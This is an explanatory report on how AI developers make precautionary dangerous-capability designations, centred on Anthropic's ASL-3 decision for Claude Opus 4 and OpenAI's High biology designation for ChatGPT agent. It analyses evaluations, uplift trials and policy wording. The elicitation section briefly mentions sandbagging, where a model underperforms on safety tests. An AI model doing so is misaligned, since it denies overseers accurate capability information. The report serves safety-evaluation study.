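# "Cannot rule out" determinations and precautionary capability designations by AI developers

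## What it means to say that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A "cannot rule out" determination is a statement by an AI developer that its tests have failed to show that a new model lacks some dangerous capability. The developer may then make a precautionary designation, which means applying the safeguards it reserves for models with that capability without having established that this model has it. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter set of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological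 harm, and that it had chosen "a precautionary approach".

Both announcements report on the evidence and state a decision about protections, but the decision does not follow automatically from the evidence. Anthropic kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if later testing showed that Opus 4 was below the relevant level. In other cases, developers have admitted similar doubts and still declared their models below the threshold.

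### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. The companies write these documents themselves and can revise them, but the wording can carry legal weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply one.

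According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the twelve set capability thresholds and compare them with test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk and the company must adopt a stronger set. The weapons threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

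OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an equivalent, the Critical Capability Level, which is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The framework also sets lower alert thresholds to signal that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

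Several of these definitions depend on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Nobody can measure uplift directly for the worst outcomes, since no company will ask people to build a weapon, so developers use evaluations that test stand-in tasks. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Its biology tests cover five stages of making and releasing a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes. For stronger evidence, it can order "deep dives", such as probing by human experts, assessments by outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

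Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A commercial model may refuse a question about pathogens, which hides whether it could have answered. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test versions that rarely refuse. OpenAI also uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and structure for a long task), and Anthropic considers what fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. Developers report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model that describes its safety tests and the decisions based on them. OpenAI has committed to disclose the scope of its testing and its reasoning for deployment, with redactions where it judges them necessary.

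### Three statuses for a tested model

After testing, a developer can rule a capability out by showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it launched before Opus 4, but warned that models in the near future might need stronger protections. A developer can also rule the capability in. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI reported that it believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. When a developer can do neither, it can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

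A model's status can change as evidence comes in. Less than four weeks before the company's finding on Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated only that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

A "cannot rule out" determination can reflect very different states of knowledge. One developer may think its model has probably crossed the threshold and want final confirmation. Another may think this unlikely but lack the tests to show that it hasn't. Anthropic anticipated the second case in a footnote to its 2025 policy, which allows for a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. A reader who learns only that a company is treating a model as High cannot tell which case applies and has to look in the system card.

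### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

One good demonstration can show that a model has a capability. For example, a model that finds an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and writes a working exploit for it, in a realistic setting, has that capability however many other attempts failed. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because it may also fail when testers prompt it badly, give it the wrong tools or too little time, or write a faulty test. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It also accounts for sandbagging, where a model does worse in a safety test than it would under real conditions. Its remedy is to use an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, to set a conservative upper bound on the scores.

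As a hypothetical example, suppose testers initially estimate a 30% chance that a model has the capability, and only a model with the capability can pass their test. A pass would show that the model has it. How much a failure lowers the estimate depends on how often the test misses a capable model. If weak elicitation makes it miss half of them, the chance after a failure is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If better elicitation cuts the misses to one in ten, the chance is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. Testers therefore need to know the miss rate to interpret a failure, but it is hard to measure because measuring it requires a model they already know to be capable.

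Anthropic's 2025 policy gives an idea of how much a developer has to establish. To rule out a threshold, the company had to:

- make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats, and that it had left out none carrying substantial risk;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that the results came from the model's abilities and not from the design of the test;
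- show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not draw useful results from a version without safety training;
- forecast, informally, whether further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

Most of the claims needed to rule out a dangerous capability are that something is absent: that no threat was overlooked, no test was broken, and no better prompt would have revealed the capability. The forecast extends the claim into the future, and Anthropic added a safety margin in case someone fine-tunes or steals the model in the months after testing.

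Developers can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability with less testing, by showing that a model cannot do something easier that the capability requires. Anthropic relied on this for its two thresholds on automated AI research. It would consider both ruled out as long as a model could not autonomously carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. Once a model can do such tasks, this method no longer works, although the model may still be well short of the thresholds themselves. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out the lower threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

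It is also hard to show that a model has a dangerous capability when the threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much the model helps a person cause harm. Answering hard virology questions correctly does not establish that an amateur with those answers would succeed in a laboratory. Tests in biology cannot come as close to the harmful act as tests in cybersecurity can, so they can neither confirm nor rule out the capability conclusively. This may be part of the reason that both companies' 2025 designations concerned biological weapons.

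### Two ways to be wrong

A developer that decides on unsettled evidence can miss a real capability and release the model with protections that are too weak, or it can designate a harmless model and take on the burden of strict protections unnecessarily. With both errors in mind, OpenAI asks for evaluations with high recall, meaning that they flag a large share of the truly capable models, and high precision, meaning that a large share of the models they flag are truly capable. With a given set of tests, lowering the threshold for flagging catches more capable models but also flags more harmless ones, so reducing both errors at once takes better tests.

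The consequences of a false alarm depend on the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic expected its new classifiers, which screen conversations and block dangerous weapons content, to occasionally block legitimate questions. It also estimated that the ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical threshold could be far more disruptive, because OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

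OpenAI reserves its main categories for harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied, and defines "severe" harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can lift a mistaken designation after more testing, but it cannot undo the harm if someone has already used a capability it missed.

### What the frameworks require when the evidence is inconclusive

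Anthropic's 2025 policy had an explicit default for unsettled cases. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks leave more to judgement, as does Anthropic's replacement policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | What the developer does when evidence is inconclusive | Does an unresolved case count as crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Acts as though the model has crossed: applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks that ASL-4 is unnecessary | Yes |
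| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | May order deep-dive research; starts work on safeguards if the model appears likely to cross | No stated rule |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | After an alert, assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan, usually with mitigations | No stated rule |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Discusses in Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold | No stated rule in the main text |

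Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough before applying the lower standard. This still required judgement, because the policy gave no number for "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. In announcing the Opus 4 protections, Anthropic wrote that the policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. It also wrote that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, which would leave the choice to the company.

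OpenAI gives the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The group can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework's sections on measuring capabilities and on safeguards do not specify which protections apply if that research is inconclusive. Its commitment to begin work on safeguards early is weaker than a commitment to deploy under them. OpenAI went further for Critical capabilities, calling for additional safeguards during the development of models it forecasts will reach that level. The framework's list of the group's options is open-ended ("can include"), so it permits but does not require a precautionary designation like the one for ChatGPT agent.

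In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. Safety cases put some of the burden back on showing that a model is safe.

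Google DeepMind builds precaution into its alert threshold, which a model reaches before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. After an alert, the company may apply mitigations, or it may adjust the threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from that level. Its rules for accepting risk cover models whose assessment indicates that they have reached a level and those whose assessment indicates that they have not, but there is no separate rule for models whose assessment is inconclusive. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

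Stelling and colleagues found that most companies keep this kind of discretion by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions. They allow that this may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled, but argue that it limits what outsiders can check. For example, under Anthropic's 2025 rule, an outsider who read that the company could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold knew which safeguards were required. The same admission from OpenAI or Google DeepMind commits the company to much less.

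Anthropic's 2026 policy has moved in the same direction. The company explained that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, and it now relies on published arguments about risk, in reports due every three to six months. The change matters little for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), because Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel weapons (CB-2), it promises protections at least as strong, covering a wider set of uses, once a model reaches the threshold. The main text has no default for a model that might have reached it.

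## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the ASL-3 protections. The company decided to prepare them before it knew whether the model would need them. It had ruled out the weapons threshold for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and released it under ASL-2, the baseline standard for all its models until then. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks used as stand-ins for biological weapons work.

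According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them. It also wanted to get started because it expected to revise them many times.

### What the protections do

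Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment protections to keep people from getting extended help with a weapon. The main protection is a set of classifiers, which are language models that screen conversations in real time. To train them, Anthropic generated artificial examples of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses and uses in between. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

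The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would add most to the risk by helping with long processes over many exchanges. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's training and the classifiers, and did not try to keep every individual fact from users. Before the launch, outside researchers were offered rewards for getting past the classifiers. Their work and other tests found a small number of jailbreaks that might have been effective. Anthropic reported that it had found fixes for these, but wrote that its first version of the protections would "almost certainly not be perfect".

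The ASL-3 security standard protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to run a copy without safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. The standard covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers who target the company specifically. At launch, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the range the company had expected.

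### The planning trial

Anthropic released Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reported the tests of both in its *System Card* (2025). It tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse. Its Frontier Red Team included the scores from every snapshot in a report, which a separate internal team then criticised.

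A controlled trial of uplift came closest to measuring the threshold. Anthropic hired participants through two outside companies and gave groups of 8 to 10 up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards, along with the research tools in Anthropic's app. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

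On average, the control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic defines total uplift as an assisted group's score divided by the control group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7's uplift in the previous round, regraded with an updated rubric, was 1.53. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors in the plan.

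Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The margin was indeed small. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had scored 70% instead of 63%, or if the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%. The control group had nine people, so one of them scoring 22.5 points lower would have reduced its average by that much.

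Differences of that size arise easily by chance in such small groups. How easily depends on what the ± means, which Anthropic does not define in its description of the trial. It could be a standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), a standard error (how uncertain the group's average is), or half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

The uncertainty in a ratio of two averages is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where their relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the ± is a standard error, the relative errors are 13/25 = 0.52 for the control group and 13/63 = 0.21 for the Opus 4 group. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of √(0.52² + 0.21²), or about 0.56. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.56), which is about 3.0, gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.6. If the ± is a standard deviation and each group had nine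 people, the standard errors are a third as large (13/√9, or about 4.3 points), and the interval shrinks to 1.8 to 3.6. The same method gives the other figures below.

| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for Opus 4 (measured: 2.53) | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 (measured: 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

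The intervals are approximate and slightly too narrow for groups this small. For Opus 4, every interval contains Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below it. Even if the ± is a standard deviation, which gives the narrowest interval, a trial measuring 2.53 would need about 117 people per group for the whole interval to fall below 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the whole interval falls below 2.8 only if the ± is a standard deviation.

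The upper line, an uplift of 5, may also have been impossible to reach in this trial. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that with a control score of 25%, an uplift of 5 would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, but if they stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guess that it is the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score, which would make 0.8 equivalent to an uplift of 5. If raw uplift is simply the difference between the scores, 0.8 would require a score of 105%.

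Even so, the trial was unusual. A comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists one such human trial at Anthropic and none at the others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But OpenAI had run an earlier one with GPT-4, according to Ho and Berg, and Meta's Llama 3 had also been tested in one.

### Red-teaming and the virology tests

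Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity also spent three days red-teaming the models, trying to get dangerous help from both the ordinary versions and versions without safeguards. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked for a written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. For Opus 4, the testers noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. They found that Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have kept many people from succeeding.

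Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". Anthropic cited this in its report on the ASL-3 protections as part of its case for activating them. It did not name the testers or describe the difference, so outsiders have little way to assess the claim.

The remaining ASL-3 tests were automated or used fixed questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed several of them.

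| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | 17 | 17 |
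| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| General laboratory biology, four tasks | Human level on all four | Approaching it on three | Reached on three |

The long virology tasks required a model with access to tools to complete every part of a complex process correctly. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above Anthropic's threshold for ruling the capability in. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its "level of concern", but it did not treat them as conclusive. One reason for caution is that testing a model working alone does not measure how much it would help an amateur. The score labels ("max of 5" and "pass@5") also suggest that the scores reflect the best of five attempts. That method suits a test for ruling a capability out because it tends to overstate what a model can do.

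Elicitation was uneven in these tests. On the first virology task, the final models did better than the helpful-only versions, even though those rarely refuse. The laboratory biology tasks ran without search or bioinformatics tools, so a better-equipped model might have scored higher. Anthropic also thought the knowledge questions had low reliability because humans graded the answers. Opus 4 scored 17 on them, slightly below the 18 that Sonnet 3.7 and an older model had reached, which would be strange if the questions tracked overall capability well.

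Anthropic called the virology questions with images "saturated" because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. It seems to have meant only that models had passed the test's threshold, so another pass could not separate a safe model from a dangerous one. It used the same word for a programming test that both new models had passed, adding that the test was "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". Ho and Berg think calling the virology test saturated was probably a mistake, since the best score any model had reached at the time was 43.8%, but their objection seems to assume that the word means near-perfect scores. Sonnet 3.7 had passed the virology threshold and still received only the baseline protections, so Anthropic had not been treating that test as decisive on its own.

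Together, the results did not clearly place Opus 4 on either side of the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the model had better biology knowledge in specific areas and used tools better, but that its performance on dangerous weapons knowledge was "mixed". Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

### Ruling out the levels above

Anthropic's policy also required it to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level of protections. For weapons, ASL-4 is meant for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons or greatly lowering the technical barriers.

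The evidence against this was mostly that Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.1, but nobody had yet measured this, and it was unclear what score would count as dangerous. Anthropic called the comparison only weak evidence, because comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual rise past an important threshold. Elicitation had a large effect here too. Opus 4 scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average fairer, because a real attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct.

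Anthropic also used six computational biology tasks from the company Faculty.ai. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four. On the other two, a substantial share of the new models' answers scored above the line, but Anthropic found that models could get high scores on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results, which is not the skill it wanted to test. A single expert also spent two days probing Opus 4 on weapons design and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards, with some uplift in at least one place.

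Anthropic assessed Opus 4's capability for automated AI research with its own suite of research tasks and a staff survey. The revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the suite, well below the 0.6 threshold for ruling the capability out. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspected that Opus 4's lower score was partly due to prompts tuned for the older model. None of the four researchers surveyed thought that Opus 4 could completely replace a junior colleague.

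Together, the tests make a stronger case for ruling out ASL-4 than any one of them does alone, because every test that compared Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 on weapons design found little or no progress. The case would be weak if Sonnet 3.7 had been close to ASL-4, but Anthropic believed it was far below that level.

Anthropic also ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. In its report on the new protections, it wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. But Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long virology tasks. Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 for scores below 50%, and it described scores in the middle range, where Sonnet 4's fell, as requiring additional evaluation. The evidence for ruling out ASL-3 came from the planning trial and from Deloitte, whose testers rated Sonnet 4 level with Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. The trial had used an earlier snapshot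 of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned further tests, which it did not expect to change the decision.

The evidence for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differed in degree. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 and scored 0.55 on the first virology task, while Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53 and scored 0.83. Anthropic was confident that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold, but not that Opus 4 was. It published no rule for combining the tests, so outsiders cannot tell at what point between these results it stopped being confident.

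### Stated gaps and the condition for lifting the protections

Anthropic acknowledged some weaknesses in its evidence. It described written planning trials as much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to learn from text). The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It had funded longer studies of laboratory skills to learn more.

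Anthropic's own testing outside biology was limited. It ran no chemical weapons tests and relied on analysis by the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that assess advanced models. Both institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results to protect secrets. Anthropic withheld some of its own thresholds and results as too sensitive, although it shared the full assessment with its outside testers.

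Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In the announcement, Anthropic said it could remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold.

That condition is looser than the rule that triggered the protections. A model just below the threshold has not surpassed it, but the 2025 policy would still have required ASL-3 for any model not sufficiently far below it. Either Anthropic meant the condition as shorthand for the full rule, or it described a way to remove the protections that its own policy did not allow. The announcement set no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

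### Whether the step was voluntary

Anthropic called the release under ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". "Precautionary" is accurate, since the company had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it can also suggest that a company did more than it had to. Anthropic encouraged this reading in the announcement with its remark about erring on the side of caution.

This is doubtful because of the policy's default for unsettled cases. Anthropic said that it had not determined, after testing, that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so releasing the model under ASL-2 would have broken the policy.

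The earlier decision was more clearly a choice, because no finding obliged Anthropic to protect its next model when it resolved, after Sonnet 3.7, to do so whatever the model's status. Having ASL-3 ready early also reduced the risk that test results would delay the launch, since Anthropic's policy committed it not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

Anthropic also had some freedom in how it interpreted the tests. The uplift of 2.53 was under the 2.8 threshold, and the score on the knowledge questions was far below the level of concern. A company could have used these two results to justify keeping the lower standard and played down the virology tasks. Anthropic instead judged the uplift result too close to the threshold to call. The company was cautious in preparing early and in interpreting the evidence, but its rule then required the protections.

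Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the risk in more worrying terms in public than the system card did. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes him telling TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". In the card, Anthropic reported that every participant's plan had critical errors.

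### Criticism of the tests

The most detailed outside assessment came from Ho and Berg, who compared the biological tests of eight AI companies three weeks after the launch. They rated Anthropic's as the most thorough, with ten kinds of test for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their main complaint about the planning trial was that outsiders could not interpret it, because Anthropic did not explain where the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from or publish the grading rubric. Publishing the rubric might have helped someone build a weapon, but Ho and Berg doubt that this risk explains every omission, since knowing whether scores stop at 100% would not help anyone build one. Readers must therefore take much of what the companies report on trust, even though a company has an incentive to test too little or to underreport a danger that would bring extra restrictions.

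The secrecy also prevents comparison between companies. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. A company that runs fewer or easier tests may have less reason to doubt that its model is safe, so a designation can depend on the testing as well as the model.

Ho and Berg also weighed objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the risk of biological weapons. One objection is that the work depends on hands-on skill, which people cannot learn from a chatbot or demonstrate in a written plan. Another is that it requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. None of the companies' tests fully addressed either point. Ho and Berg found both objections reasonable but not decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important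 than the other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory.

Settling the matter would probably take trials in which people do physical laboratory work. These could still overstate the uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would lack. They could understate it if they are much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less motivated than a real attacker.

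Ho and Berg concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The two judgements are compatible because a poor result on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a good result leaves the level of risk unclear. Opus 4's results were too good to support a rule-out. Most of the flaws that Ho and Berg found make it harder to tell how dangerous Opus 4 was, and that uncertainty favours the protections under a rule that requires developers to show that a model is safe.

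The flaws matter more for the models that Anthropic cleared. If people outside the company cannot check where the 2.8 threshold came from, they also cannot check whether Sonnet 4's 1.70 was safely below it.

### The dispute over earlier commitments

Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, raised a different objection on the day of the launch. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete argued that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without doing so, and that it had quietly dropped the promise.

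A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since a revision in October 2024, the ASL levels had referred to sets of safety measures, and the policy no longer required the company to define the next level in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds that call for ASL-4. Obsolete added this reply to the article and acknowledged that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's page of past versions, discussed the change. It maintained that the original promise had been more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4, which the current policy did not cover in detail.

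Obsolete also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic disputed that it could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. No executive can change the policy alone, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it created. Obsolete accepted that Anthropic appeared to be keeping most of its commitments and had adopted substantial protections while unsure that it needed them.

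The complaint bears on the Opus 4 decision because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4, which required a description of the danger and tests that would detect it. Its policy set a threshold, but in the system card Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary" and expected to revise that work. It reported no fixed pass mark for the expert's two days of probing and no clear threshold for the questions on biological engineering. The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to decide what those tests should look for before it trained a model at the level of Opus 4.

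## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 treated as High in biology, July and August 2025

On 18 June 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold in biology. It added that its current models, such as the reasoning model o3, were still below the threshold. OpenAI had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI had not explained how it reached that conclusion or which results would change its mind.

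In the June notice, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It planned laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks, but it intended to add protections without waiting for the results. It also considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the protections should be. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI official who wanted "near perfection" from the protections, with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

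### The designation and the reason for it

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It combined a tool that writes research reports from many online sources with one that operates a web browser. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

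That shortened version of the threshold leaves out the comparison with the tools of 2021 and the definition of a novice, which in OpenAI's framework is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Both details affect how much the tests can show.

OpenAI based the decision on a trend. ChatGPT agent was an "incremental improvement" on models that were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI believed that several such improvements could together push a model over it, even if each might look minor in isolation. Anthropic had raised the same worry about comparing Opus 4 only with its predecessor. But this reasoning does not show that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold, and it would have applied almost as well to o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold a month earlier.

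### The question sets

OpenAI's own biology tests included four question sets, which it gave to a helpful-only version of the model where relevant. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, helped write two of the sets.

| Test | Design | Result for ChatGPT agent | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Written answers on five stages of making and releasing a weapon, graded by an older OpenAI model | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing | None reported |
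| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions with images, from SecureBio | No higher than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Troubleshooting of published protocols | 108 short-answer questions about errors in laboratory procedures | Highest of the models tested | Below the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus (54%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Unpublished multiple-choice questions on hands-on work | Browsing raised scores somewhat | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) |

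The new system clearly outperformed o3 only on the questions about published protocols, and that result depended on how OpenAI cleaned the data. A model that can browse may find the answer to a test question online, which raises its score without showing that it can solve the problem. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median expert. In July, after removing more cases of answers found online, it reported a lower score for o3, and no model scored above the median expert.

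The virology questions did not distinguish the models either, because even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average. Ho and Berg had warned a month earlier that such question sets saturate quickly and have uncertain implications for real risk. They counted about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations as benchmarks of this kind.

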